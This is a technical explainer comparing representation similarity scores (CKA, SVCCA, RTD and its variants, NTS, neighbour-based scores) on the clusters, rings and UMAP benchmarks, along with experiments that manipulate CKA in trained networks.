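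With strips, CKA falls at every step. Two strips make the same two halves as two sectors, so the first row has 0.49 twice. As the number of strips grows, their order around the circle matches the original layout less closely. The leftmost and rightmost strips, which were farthest apart, become neighbours on the circle.

Expressed as a difference, linear CKA would have a tau of −1 when the clusters are sectors, +1 when they are strips, and no stable order when the cut ignores position. CKA could therefore follow the number of clusters in some clouds and run opposite to it in others, even if the clouds look much alike in an unlabeled plot.

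CKA also depends on where each part is moved, even when the cut stays the same. The four sectors give a CKA of 0.71, but swapping the destinations of two neighbouring sectors lowers it to 0.40. The four clusters still have the same members and are centred on the same four points. This drop is larger than the change in CKA from three sectors to twelve.

The published tau of 0.23 helps to identify how *Representation Topology Divergence* cut the point cloud into clusters. In the sector or strip version, sampling noise might swap the order of the scores for 10 and 12 clusters, which are close together, but it could hardly turn a tau of −1 or +1 into 0.23. The result suggests a cut that ignores position, which is also the easiest to program, although more elaborate cuts could produce a tau near zero too.

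### "Chaotic" and "insensitive"

Two later papers' descriptions of CKA on this test seem to conflict. Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) write in *RTD-Lite* that CKA "changes chaotically" as the number of clusters grows, while Wang and Hu call it "largely insensitive" to the same change.

Both descriptions fit a score with an expected value near 0.02 and a spread of 0.01. On an axis from 0 to 1, seven such values form a flat line along the bottom. On an axis stretched to fit them, they zigzag, because one may be twice as large as the next. Neither description would fit the sector cut, which would produce a smooth climb from 0.49 to 0.82.

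A researcher who got a CKA of 0.02 for one pair of networks and 0.03 for another would call both pairs unrelated, and would be unlikely to draw conclusions from which scored higher. CKA's erratic behaviour in this test is therefore confined to values that most readers would round to zero. After a random regrouping and a move of ten standard deviations, the new layout could also defensibly be called "almost unrelated" to the original. The test is much stronger evidence that linear CKA is insensitive to the number of clusters than that it makes large, unpredictable jumps when the number changes.

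### What seven comparisons can establish

Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven values, 28% have a tau at least as high as CKA's 0.23, 39% at least as high as SVCCA's 0.14, and 12% at least as high as IMD's 0.43. IMD puts only two more of the 21 pairs in the right order than linear CKA does. These results give no reason to rank the three scores against one another, or to prefer one RBF bandwidth to another because it gave a tau of 0.23 instead of 0.04.

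A score that reliably followed the number of clusters would have a tau near 1, and only one of the 5,040 possible orders gives a tau of exactly 1. The low taus are therefore good evidence that linear CKA and SVCCA do not follow the number of clusters in this construction, but they reveal little about finer questions, such as whether CKA has a slight tendency in the right direction. All seven comparisons use the same original cloud, and the standard deviation of tau for seven randomly ordered items is about 0.32, so a second cloud of 300 points could easily have given linear CKA a tau of −0.2.

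Averaging over a few hundred new clouds would settle the question with little compute. If the cut ignores position, the formulas predict an average tau of about −0.1 for linear CKA expressed as a difference, with the negative value coming entirely from the cloud with two clusters.

The later papers add less independent evidence than their number suggests. For their table of taus, Tulchinskii and colleagues calculated their own score but reused the earlier values for CKA, SVCCA and IMD. Three of the five people who wrote *RTD-Lite* also wrote the original paper. Wang and Hu ran the test separately, with the same design of 300 points and 2 to 12 clusters on a circle. All three papers introduce scores meant to do what CKA does not, and the test highlights that difference. A figure caption in *RTD-Lite* states that "rival measures fail", while the conference slides for *Representation Topology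 Divergence* make the weaker claim that RTD "often outperforms" CKA, IMD and SVCCA.

### SVCCA and a threshold in the wrong place

SVCCA has an additional problem with two clusters. With three or more clusters and a cut that ignores position, both canonical correlations are about 1/√51, so the score is about 0.14. Chance raises this to roughly 0.15, with a spread of 0.04. As with CKA, the expected score is the same for three to twelve clusters.

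With two clusters, only one coordinate of each point changes. If the two parts move left and right, the vertical coordinates stay the same, so one canonical correlation is 1. The other is about 0.10, which makes the average 0.55 if SVCCA keeps both directions.

Whether SVCCA keeps both directions depends on the random sample. The variance is 101 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical one, so the horizontal direction holds 101/102, or 99.02%, of the total. *Representation Topology Divergence* used a truncation threshold of 0.99. If that threshold refers to variance, the horizontal direction alone just meets it on average. SVCCA then drops the vertical direction, which matched perfectly, and the score is near 0.10. In a sample of 300 points, however, the vertical variance fluctuates by about 8%, and in roughly two samples out of five it is large enough for SVCCA to keep both directions.

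The two-cluster cloud therefore ranks as either by far the most similar to the original or one of the least similar, depending on the sample. It is in six of the 21 pairs used to compute tau. If all six go from wrongly ordered to correctly ordered, tau rises by 12/21, or 0.57, four times the published value of 0.14.

If the threshold instead applies to the sum of singular values, as in the appendix formula of the original SVCCA paper, the horizontal direction accounts for only 91% of it. SVCCA then always keeps both directions, and the score at two clusters is always about 0.55. The expected tau is 6/21, or 0.29, because the six pairs that include the two-cluster cloud are ordered correctly and the other fifteen are ordered at random. The published 0.14 is compatible with either definition, another sign that a single tau from seven clouds is a weak basis for distinguishing between alternatives.

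### Other scores on the same clouds

A Gaussian kernel did not fix the problem with CKA at any of the three bandwidths. When the cut does not depend on position, whether two points share a cluster is unrelated to how close they were in the original cloud, so giving more weight to shared clusters, as a narrow kernel could in principle do, does not help. If the bandwidth is a fraction of the median distance in each cloud, it is also much wider in the altered cloud, where the median distance is several times larger. The kernel then assigns almost equal similarities to points in the same cluster, and the distances that the cut preserved have little influence.

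Ranking distances does not help much either. Wang and Hu ran the clusters test with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists. They used a rank correlation, which removes the extra weight that squaring gives to long distances. The results were still very similar to CKA's, which they attribute to both methods using the full set of distances. In the altered cloud, between half and 92% of the pairs lie in different clusters, and their distances depend mainly on where on the circle the parts happened to be placed.

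IMD does not depend on how points are paired, so shuffling the points of one cloud would not change its score. The score can therefore respond to the visible change from one blob to two or twelve, regardless of how the blob is cut. Ignoring the pairing is a drawback when comparing networks, because two networks that each form ten equally shaped clusters but sort the inputs into them differently would get the same score as two networks that agree on every input.

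### Five rings against fewer

The rings test changes the number of separate pieces in a point cloud while keeping its centre fixed. It starts with 500 points distributed uniformly at random over a circle of radius 1 and moves them onto concentric circles with radii between 0.5 and 1.5. It then uses each score to compare the five-ring cloud first with itself, then with clouds of 4, 3, 2 and 1 rings.

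Here too, the covariances give a simple prediction. Assume that each point keeps its angle, that every ring holds the same number of points, that the radii are evenly spaced, and that a point's radius is unrelated to its angle. The two coordinates then behave alike, and linear CKA depends only on the radii. List the radius of every point in one cloud and, in the same order, its radius in the other. CKA is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists:

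CKA = (Σ rᵢsᵢ)² / (Σ rᵢ² · Σ sᵢ²),

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the radii of point i in the two clouds.

Five rings with radii 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 have a mean radius of 1 and a mean squared radius of 1.125. Compared with a single ring, where every point has the same radius, they give a CKA of 1/1.125, or 0.89. Compared with two rings of radii 0.5 and 1.5, the CKA depends on which points go to the inner ring. It is 0.94 if points from the smaller rings go there, 0.71 if the assignment is random, and 0.51 if the inner points go to the outer ring and vice versa.

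| Five rings compared with | Inner points stay inner | Assignment is random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rings | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 3 rings | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 2 rings | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 1 ring | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When the inner points stay inner, CKA decreases as the number of rings decreases, so a single ring scores lowest. If points are instead assigned to rings at random, the single ring scores highest. A single ring contains no information about the original radii, whereas two rings with random membership contain wrong information, which lowers CKA more.

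SVCCA should rank the clouds in the same order as CKA. In this construction, the two canonical correlations are equal, and each is the cosine, while CKA is the cosine squared. Taking a square root doesn't change the order, so the two scores should have the same tau. The published value is −0.2 for both.

The sign of that value needs care. Five comparisons form ten pairs, and a tau of −0.2 means that four pairs go one way and six the other. CKA between the five rings and themselves is 1, which no other comparison can exceed. If CKA entered the calculation as a difference score, the four pairs that include the self-comparison would therefore be ordered correctly, and the other six would all have to be wrong. CKA would then have rated one ring as closest to five rings, followed by two, three and four, but neither column of the table has that order.

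If CKA was instead entered as a similarity, a successful score would have a negative tau. A random assignment would give −0.4, and swapping the scores for three and four rings would change this to −0.2. Those two scores, 0.76 and 0.78, are close enough for sampling noise to swap them in roughly one run out of ten. Treating CKA as a similarity fits the formulas better, and makes its −0.2 a weak result in the right direction. Tulchinskii and colleagues judge the scores by the absolute value of tau, so their conclusion is the same either way.

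The small number of comparisons also weakens the evidence for the scores that did well. Any score that ranks two identical clouds as the most similar gets four of the ten pairs right. If it ranked the remaining four clouds at random, it would still have a one in six chance of reaching IMD's tau of 0.8 or better.

### Maps of handwritten digits

The last of the three tests uses real data, but the representations are still constructed for the test. They are made with UMAP, a method that reduces high-dimensional data to a few dimensions, usually two, and is designed to keep similar items close together. *Representation Topology Divergence* applied UMAP to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with the number of neighbours used for each image set to 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200. With few neighbours, UMAP emphasises local structure and produces crisp clusters. As the number increases, it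 gives more weight to the global layout, and the clusters often overlap.

Maps made with similar settings should be more alike than maps made with very different ones, but CKA was higher between the 10-neighbour and 200-neighbour maps than between the 10-neighbour and 20-neighbour maps. Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the comparison and again found a "chaotic pattern" in CKA, while RTD and their own score rose steadily. Wang and Hu also found that CKA did not reflect the gradual change.

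Judging from the formulas, the likely cause is that cluster positions account for almost all the variance in a two-dimensional map with ten compact clusters, one for each digit. Suppose two maps both place ten equal, tight clusters evenly around a circle. Linear CKA between the maps is 0.93 if two neighbouring digits trade places, but 0.52 if two digits on opposite sides do. In both cases, the number of clusters, their members and their tightness are the same in the two maps.

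The test is meant to detect a different change, the scattering of points within clusters. If the second map keeps every cluster in place but scatters the points inside them until the scatter makes up 10% of the total variance, neighbouring clusters are about 2.6 standard deviations apart and overlap at their edges. CKA with the tight map is still 0.90. One exchange of distant clusters can therefore lower CKA more than blurring all ten clusters does.

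UMAP can produce such exchanges because its result depends partly on a random start and it preserves long distances less faithfully than short ones. A difference in placement between the 10-neighbour and 20-neighbour maps would be enough to produce the odd ranking. Comparing maps made with the same setting from different random starts would show how much of the variation in CKA comes from placement alone.

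The correct result is also less certain in this test than in the other two. The clusters and rings tests fix the number of pieces by construction, whereas this one fixes only a software setting and assumes that the maps grow apart in the same order as the settings. If two large clusters changed sides between 10 and 20 neighbours and returned at 200, CKA would have reflected the layout correctly but failed to detect the gradual loss of separation between the clusters.

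## Scores designed to detect cluster changes, on the same tests

Linear CKA works from covariances, while several later scores use which inputs lie near each other and the distance at which groups of inputs join up. On the clusters test, Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) put the seven clouds in perfect order, but its faster version, RTD-Lite, exactly reversed that order.

### How RTD works

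To compare two paired clouds X and Y, RTD first measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each cloud. It then divides each cloud's distances by their 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of them fall below, so that the two clouds have comparable sizes.

We link two inputs in X if their distance in X is no larger than a threshold, and do the same in Y. Inputs connected by a chain of links form a group, and these groups merge as the threshold grows from zero. A combined graph links two inputs if they are close enough in either cloud, so the distance between them in this graph is the smaller of their distances in X and Y.

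The combined graph contains every link of X and usually some more. If the extra links join two groups that are still separate in X, RTD opens a bar at that threshold and closes it when the two groups also join in X. A long bar means that some inputs are close together in Y but far apart in X. Extra links can also close a loop that X lacks, which opens a bar that lasts until X has the same loop or further links fill it in.

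Persistent homology keeps such records by listing the thresholds at which each group or loop appears and disappears. *Representation Topology Divergence* applies it to an enlarged graph that encodes both X and the combined graph, so a single calculation finds all the bars. RTD adds up their lengths, repeats the comparison with Y in place of X, and averages the two sums. For large datasets, it averages the results from several random batches, usually ten, of 500 inputs each. RTD is a difference score that is 0 when all distances agree and has no upper limit.

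### RTD-Lite and minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. These are also the links at which groups merge as the threshold grows. Tulchinskii and colleagues prove that the total length of the bars for merging groups therefore equals the length of the tree of X minus the length of the tree of the combined graph. RTD-Lite computes this difference in both directions and leaves out the loops.

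RTD-Lite can be worked out by hand for the evenly spaced row X = 0, 1, 2, 3 and the two pairs Y = 0, 1, 10, 11 from before, without rescaling. No two inputs are farther apart in X than in Y, so the combined graph equals the graph of X. Its tree has three links of length 1, which total 3, and the tree of Y has links of length 1, 9 and 1, which total 11. RTD-Lite is therefore 3 − 3 = 0 in the direction of X and 11 − 3 = 8 in the direction of Y. The 8 is the length of a single bar, which runs from threshold 1, where the two pairs join in the combined graph, to threshold 9, where they join in Y. This example has no loops, so full RTD also gives 0 and 8.

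Rescaling divides the distances in each cloud by their 0.9 quantile, which is 2.5 for X and 10.5 for Y with the usual interpolation. Neighbours in X are then 0.40 apart, while the two points of a pair in Y are 0.10 apart. Each cloud now has some distances that are shorter than the corresponding ones in the other, and RTD-Lite is 0.61 in the direction of X and 0.46 in the direction of Y. The discrepancy in the direction of X was zero before rescaling and is now the larger of the two, because dividing by 10.5 shrank the distances within the pairs in Y.

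### SRTD and NTS

RTD's two directions can differ greatly, and averaging them hides this. Wang and Hu proposed a symmetric version, SRTD, which replaces the two comparisons with one. It compares the combined graph with a stricter graph that links two inputs only if they are close in both clouds, so the distance between two inputs in the stricter graph is the larger of their distances in the two clouds. The fast version, SRTD-lite, is the total length of the tree built from the larger distances minus that of the tree built from the smaller ones. For the four points without rescaling, it is 11 − 3 = 8.

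The other score, Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), uses only the order of the lengths. It takes every link that belongs to the minimum spanning tree of X or of Y, lists the lengths of these links in both clouds, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. A variant replaces each length with the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to the same group. NTS runs from −1 to 1 and needs no rescaling, since multiplying all distances by a constant leaves their ranks unchanged. NTS resembles RSA, which correlates two full lists of distances, but it uses only the pairs at which groups merge.

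NTS has no value for the evenly spaced row, because all three links in its tree have the same length and there are no ranks to correlate. Making the middle gap slightly wider or narrower solves this. The table compares the pairs at 0, 1, 10, 11 with two such rows and two other arrangements, using scores calculated from the definitions. RTD-Lite includes the rescaling and averages both directions.

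| Compared with 0, 1, 10, 11 | Linear CKA | RTD-Lite (0 = same) | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2.1, 3.1 (nearly even row) | 0.89 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1.9, 2.9 (nearly even row) | 0.86 | 0.56 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 100, 101 (wider gap) | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 1, 11 (two inputs trade places) | 0.04 | 0.76 | −1 |

The two nearly even rows are almost the same cloud, yet one gets the highest possible NTS score and the other the lowest. The score depends on whether the middle gap is the longest or shortest link. In a cloud of many points, a single near-tie changes NTS very little, but many near-ties could change it a lot. The example also shows that NTS can be 1 when one cloud has two clear clusters and the other has hardly any clustering.

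### Opposite orders on the clusters test

On clusters, RTD has a tau of 1.0 and RTD-Lite has a tau of −1.0. On rings, both have 0.8, the same as IMD. Wang and Hu report that SRTD, SRTD-lite and NTS all follow the expected order on clusters, with difference rising and similarity falling as the number of clusters increases. A topological score can still fail. *Representation Topology Divergence* reports a tau of −0.52 on the same clouds for an earlier topological score, which was designed as a training loss for autoencoders.

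Islam, who is outside the group that developed RTD, repeated both tests with Liu and Sarkar in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025). They confirmed that RTD follows the number of clusters and of rings, while CKA at its usual bandwidth and SVCCA do not.

RTD gets the number of clusters in the right order because of its loops, even though the original paper presents the result as the detection of "cluster structures". In each direction, RTD is the sum of the bars for merging groups, which make up RTD-Lite, and the bars for loops. When Tulchinskii and colleagues ran both scores on the clusters test, RTD rose and RTD-Lite fell, so the loop bars must have grown by more than the group bars shrank.

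The loops probably come from how the test cuts the cloud. If the cut ignores position, points from all parts are mixed together in the original cloud, so short links from the original connect the parts at many places in the combined graph. One link is enough to join two parts, and further links can close loops. With more parts, more of the original neighbours end up in different parts, so there are more of these links.

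### Why RTD-Lite runs backwards

Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that clusters on a circle of radius 10 "tend to create a single cluster" as their number grows, which would make them more like the original cloud. A rough calculation supports this only in part. It assumes that the cloud is split into clusters regardless of where its points lie, and it uses the typical length of a minimum spanning tree through normally distributed points.

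| Clusters | RTD-Lite, direction of the original cloud | RTD-Lite, direction of the altered cloud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 6 | 11 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 9 | 1.0 | 5 |

In the direction of the altered cloud, RTD-Lite measures the gaps between clusters. Adding clusters creates more gaps but makes each one narrower, so their total width rises and then falls. This is the effect the explanation describes, and it is small.

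Most of the decline occurs in the direction of the original cloud and comes from rescaling. The altered cloud is about seven times as wide as the original, so dividing by the 0.9 quantile shrinks the distances inside each part to about a seventh of those in the original. The combined graph uses these shorter links. Connecting the points within two dense parts of 150 points takes a total length of about 3, compared with 17 for the tree of the original cloud. With twelve parts of 25 points, the total is about 8, because randomly cutting a cloud into more parts makes each part sparser. The difference from the original therefore drops from 14 to 9.

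In Wang and Hu's measurements, which fit this account, RTD's two directions differ by 13.1 with two clusters and by 7.7 with twelve. The estimated differences for RTD-Lite are about 13 and 8. The same thinning raises the SRTD-lite score instead, because its stricter graph keeps the larger distances. Inside each part, these are the distances of the original cloud, so sparser parts give a longer tree. By the same kind of estimate, the score roughly doubles between two clusters and twelve. Wang and Hu call RTD-Lite's trend "anomalous" and conclude that a robust score needs both the larger and the smaller distances.

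The reversal also depends on the size of the circle. At a radius of 100, the estimate for RTD-Lite rises from about 8.9 with two clusters to about 9.6 with twelve. The tau of −1.0 is therefore due to this layout as much as to the score.

### Is the number of clusters a fair yardstick?

All these results depend on the assumption that twelve clusters differ more from one cluster than two clusters do. The geometry of the test makes this doubtful. With two clusters, the centres are 20 units apart. With twelve, neighbouring centres are 5.2 units apart, and each cluster extends about two units in every direction, so the edges nearly touch. A few more clusters would close the circle into a ring. A score that counts separate pieces would then rate the ring as similar to the original single cluster, although a score that counts loops would still distinguish them.

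Other reasonable measures rank the altered clouds differently. One such measure is the distance that points travel. Every part moves exactly ten units from its original position, however many parts there are, so by this measure all seven altered clouds are equally different from the original. The flat CKA scores are consistent with this result.

The best argument for the expected order is that when the cut ignores position, each additional part separates more points from their nearest neighbours. Anyone who cares about which inputs are close to each other should then expect the difference to grow. But if the cut follows the positions of the points, as with sectors pushed outwards, most neighbours stay together even with twelve clusters, so the same number of clusters can involve very different amounts of change.

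Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, give two reasons to care more about neighbours than about the distances between clusters. Once two stimuli are perfectly distinguishable, moving them farther apart does not make them easier to distinguish. In a high-dimensional space, a flat boundary can usually separate any grouping of randomly placed clusters from the rest, whatever their exact layout. They propose rescaling distances before comparing representations, so that those below a lower limit become 0, those above an upper limit become 1, and those in between rise linearly from 0 to 1. If the upper limit were below the gap between clusters, widening the gap would have no effect, but moving an input to another cluster would. Their argument supports part of the test's premise, that cluster membership matters, but it gives no reason to count clusters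 and would make the radius of the circle irrelevant.

Tulchinskii and colleagues count RTD-Lite's tau of −1.0 as a success because they judge scores by the absolute value of tau, as do Islam and colleagues. By that standard, linear CKA would get a perfect result on the sector version of the test, where its tau is −1. But users need to know a score's direction to interpret it, and RTD-Lite's direction on this test changes with the radius.

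The designers of RTD also designed the clusters and rings tests, so the tests favour properties they already had in mind. Islam and colleagues added a case that the original tests leave out, comparing two uniform clouds close together with the same two clouds moved farther apart. They argue that the score should stay high because the topology does not change, but both RTD and CKA failed. They suggest that RTD loses local structure because it adds up bars over all scales. A simpler explanation is that the wider gap raises the 0.9 quantile used for rescaling, which shrinks the distances inside both clouds, as happened to RTD-Lite in the four-point example with the wider gap.

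### Scores based on nearest neighbours

If the argument for the clusters test depends on neighbours, a score can count them directly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an input's q nearest neighbours in one representation that are also among its q nearest in the other, averaged over all n inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used it to compare vision and language models. The score is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both representations, and about q/(n − 1) if the pairing is random.

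This score should do well on the clusters test. When the cut ignores position, an input keeps only the original neighbours that land in its own cluster, so the expected overlap is about 0.50 with two clusters, 0.16 with six and 0.08 with twelve. The overlap should also fall as the number of sectors or strips increases, because each additional cut separates more neighbours. Linear CKA, by contrast, rises, stays flat or falls depending on which of these three kinds of cut the test uses.

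However, the score ignores everything beyond the neighbour lists. With one neighbour per input, the overlap for the four arrangements in the earlier table is 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, so the score does not distinguish two well-separated pairs from the nearly even row with the slightly wider middle gap. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the score depends only on the rank order of distances and disregards global geometry. If ten clusters of 100 inputs each change places without changing internally, a score with ten neighbours stays at 1.

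The meaning of "near" depends on q and the size of the dataset. With q = 10 and 1,000 inputs in ten equal clusters, all ten neighbours of a typical input come from its own cluster. With only 50 inputs, each cluster has five members, so at least six of the ten neighbours must come from other clusters, and the score depends on how the clusters are arranged. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score reaches 1 for any two representations once q is large enough to cover the whole dataset. Reports of overlap should therefore include both q and the dataset size.

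CKNNA, also from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is a compromise between neighbour overlap and CKA. It computes CKA using only the pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. Distances within neighbourhoods still affect the score, but a distant cluster cannot dominate it through the excluded pairs. As the neighbourhood size q grows, fewer pairs are excluded, and CKNNA becomes ordinary CKA when q covers the whole sample.

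Islam and colleagues tested a similar score, kCKA, which applies a Gaussian kernel only to each point's nearest neighbours. It followed the clusters and rings when the number of neighbours was small but failed when it was large, probably because of the clusters' size. With twelve clusters of 25 points, any list of more than 24 neighbours includes points from other clusters, so the positions of the clusters start to matter again.

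Their own proposal, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), uses the kernel from UMAP, the method used for the maps of handwritten digits. A point's nearest neighbour gets a similarity of 1, its other listed neighbours get less the farther away they are, and all other points get 0. MKA sets the bandwidth, or distance scale, separately for each point so that the point's similarities always add up to the same total. It then compares the two tables of similarities much as CKA does, but centers them only by rows.

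MKA tracked changes in both the rings and the clusters at every number of neighbours that Islam and colleagues tried. When two uniform clouds were moved apart, it settled at a high, constant value. Both results follow from MKA's local scale, because a gap beyond the listed neighbours has no effect. For the same reason, MKA is poor at detecting whether clusters have moved farther apart.

### Trees as a global comparison

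Minimum spanning trees show how clusters connect, which neighbour lists leave out. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of links that the trees of two representations have in common, and presents this score as a global counterpart to neighbour overlap. Unlike RTD-Lite, the score ignores the lengths of the links.

However, a tree contains little information about how clusters are arranged. If 1,000 inputs form ten well-separated clusters, the tree has 999 links, and only nine of them run between clusters. Completely rearranging the clusters can therefore change the shared-link score by less than 1%. NTS has nearly the same limitation, although the nine long links have the highest ranks. The links between clusters have more influence in RTD-Lite because they are longer.

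Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They prove that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half the tree. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were of this kind, so counting shared links mostly measures shared nearest neighbours. They also prove that neither the tree nor the neighbour lists can be determined from the other, so the two still carry distinct information.

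### The same order of distances, but low CKA

Suppose sorting all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest gives the same order in two representations. Every input then has the same neighbours in both, and the two minimum spanning trees have the same links. Shi and colleagues prove that linear CKA can still be low, because it depends on the sizes of the distances. It can come close to 0 if the inputs vary in far fewer directions than there are inputs.

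Starting from the ten equidistant clusters, we can move each of the 1,000 inputs the same distance along its own direction, at right angles to the original data and to every other input's direction. This adds the same constant to every squared distance between two inputs, so the order of the distances doesn't change. As the constant grows, linear CKA with the original falls towards 0.09, the value for ten clusters split into 1,000. Neighbour overlap, shared tree links and NTS all stay at 1, provided the clusters have a little spread so that no distances are tied.

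The low CKA reflects a real change in the clusters rather than a failure of the score. When the constant is large, two inputs from the same cluster are almost as far apart as two from different clusters, so a method that looks for compact groups would have trouble finding any. CKA detects this loss of separation, but the scores based on order do not. A researcher who found perfect neighbour overlap and a CKA of 0.09 would know that the two networks rank similarities in the same way, but not that both separate the inputs into ten distinct groups.

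### Costs and limits

RTD is much slower than CKA. On the seven comparisons of the clusters test, RTD took 19.7 seconds and CKA took 0.07 seconds. On the rings test, RTD took 144 seconds and CKA took 0.7 seconds. In the worst case, RTD's running time grows with the cube of the number of links, triangles and larger simplexes in the graph, and that number rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 50,000 inputs, RTD ran out of memory on the graphics card that Tulchinskii and colleagues used, while RTD-Lite took 3.75 minutes and CKA took 36 minutes. Linear CKA can be faster than this, because its second form uses tables of units instead of tables of inputs and so avoids most of the computation at this size.

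The values of RTD, RTD-Lite and SRTD depend on the number of inputs. The minimum spanning tree through n random points in a plane has a length roughly proportional to √n, so four times as many points give about twice the length. In high-dimensional clouds, the length grows almost in proportion to n. RTD values computed on batches of 500 are therefore comparable only with values computed at the same batch size. Wang and Hu also found that a few pairs of inputs sometimes produce very long bars that make up much of the total, a problem similar to CKA's sensitivity to a distant cluster.

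NTS has a bounded scale, and in a benchmark by Wang and Hu with 5,000 to 30,000 inputs, it was faster to compute than both SRTD-lite and RTD-Lite. It cannot serve as a training loss because ranks change in jumps and provide no gradient. RTD-Lite and SRTD do provide one, and their designers used them to train autoencoders that preserve the structure of the data.

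## Experiments that move clusters inside a trained network

Researchers can use only the geometry of a constructed point cloud to judge whether a similarity score should have changed. With a trained classifier, they can also test whether the classes are still separable and the answers still correct. Davari and colleagues applied this check to CKA by moving clusters of points while leaving the classification almost intact. They started with an artificial cloud and then used networks trained on CIFAR-10.

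### Two cubes

The artificial cloud has 10,000 points drawn uniformly from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 units away along the first axis. The gap of 0.1 between the cubes allows a flat boundary to separate them. Davari and colleagues moved the whole second cube in a random direction and compared the cloud before and after. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. RBF CKA fell about as far at the wider bandwidths but did not change at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance.

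The subset-translation theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for linear CKA in this cloud. By the covariance formula, the score falls to 0.47 after a move of 5 units and 0.22 after 10. The large effect of such short moves, which surprised Davari and colleagues, comes from the number of dimensions. The original cloud spreads its variance almost evenly over 1,000 directions. After a move of 5 units, the direction between the cubes holds only about 7% of the total variance, but that is 80 times as much as any other direction. Because CKA works with squared variances, this one direction makes up 86% of the sum of squared variances.

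The narrow kernel behaves differently because points in the same cube are also far apart. Two typical points are about 12.9 units apart if they are in the same cube and about 13.0 if they are in different cubes. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, the similarity between two typical points is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and practically zeros elsewhere. As long as the bandwidth still reflects distances inside a cube, the altered cloud has the same matrix and the score stays at 1. The score would also stay at 1 if all 20,000 points were shuffled at random, so it does not show that the narrow kernel detects the two cubes.

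Two points at the median distance from each other have a similarity of 0.14 when the bandwidth is half the median distance, and 0.61 when it is the full median. Moving the cubes apart pushes the similarity between points in different cubes towards 0 but doesn't change the similarity between points in the same cube. The altered Gram matrix therefore has two clear blocks that the original lacks, and RBF CKA falls.

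A narrow kernel can be more informative on real images, which are less evenly spread. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that RBF CKA at the 0.2 setting was more sensitive than linear CKA to which images were used. Even between random subsets of 30,000 images, it varied slightly more than linear CKA did between subsets of 10,000.

Davari and colleagues say the move preserves both the local geometry and the topology of the cloud. It does preserve local geometry, since all distances inside each cube stay the same, but the claim about topology is doubtful. A flat boundary separates the original cubes, but in terms of distance they are hardly two clusters. By a rough calculation, three in ten points have their nearest neighbour in the other cube. A method that links nearby points would find one cluster before the move and two after it,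 so part of the fall in CKA reflects a real change in cluster structure.

### Moving a class, and moving one image

For a more realistic test, Davari and colleagues took a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and recorded its activations for 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output. They fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that finds flat boundaries with wide margins, which separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries, repeated this for each class, and averaged the results. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to 0, even though a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions.

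In the earlier calculation with ten tight, equidistant clusters, CKA levelled off at 1/3 as one cluster moved away. By the same theorem, a drop to nearly 0 implies that the gap between the moved class and the other nine accounted for very little of the layer's original variance. The real layer therefore had much more scatter, or much less even spacing, than the idealised one.

Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances, as in the earlier calculation with ten clusters. Klabunde and colleagues summarise this result by saying that moving one instance can bring CKA almost to zero. That is correct, but leaving out the distance makes the score sound more fragile than it is.

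Both tests altered recorded activations without passing them through the rest of the network. They therefore show only that a suitable linear classifier works on both versions, not that the network itself would give the same outputs.

### Retraining a network to match a chosen map

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues changed a trained network's weights by retraining it for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained it to reproduce its original outputs while matching a CKA map that they had chosen in advance. A CKA map is a table of the CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers use such maps to compare architectures. If accuracy on held-out images fell too far, the procedure reduced the weight given to matching the map by a fifth. Otherwise, it increased that weight.

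The table gives test accuracy before and after retraining for three kinds of target map.

| Network and score | Before | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.2 × median | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.4 × median | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
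| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.8 × median | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Making layers look more similar reduced performance by at most 0.6 percentage points. Making them look dissimilar sometimes reduced it more, by 3.5 points for the transformer and 4.2 points for one RBF bandwidth. For linear CKA on the convolutional network, the drop was half a point whether the layers were made to look more or less similar.

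Davari and colleagues also used implausible target maps, including pictures of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. The retrained networks roughly reproduced these pictures and had accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also retrained wide networks to have the map of a narrow one, which removed the pattern that earlier work had associated with width. Accuracy was 93.7% to 93.9% before this retraining and 93.2% to 94.1% after it.

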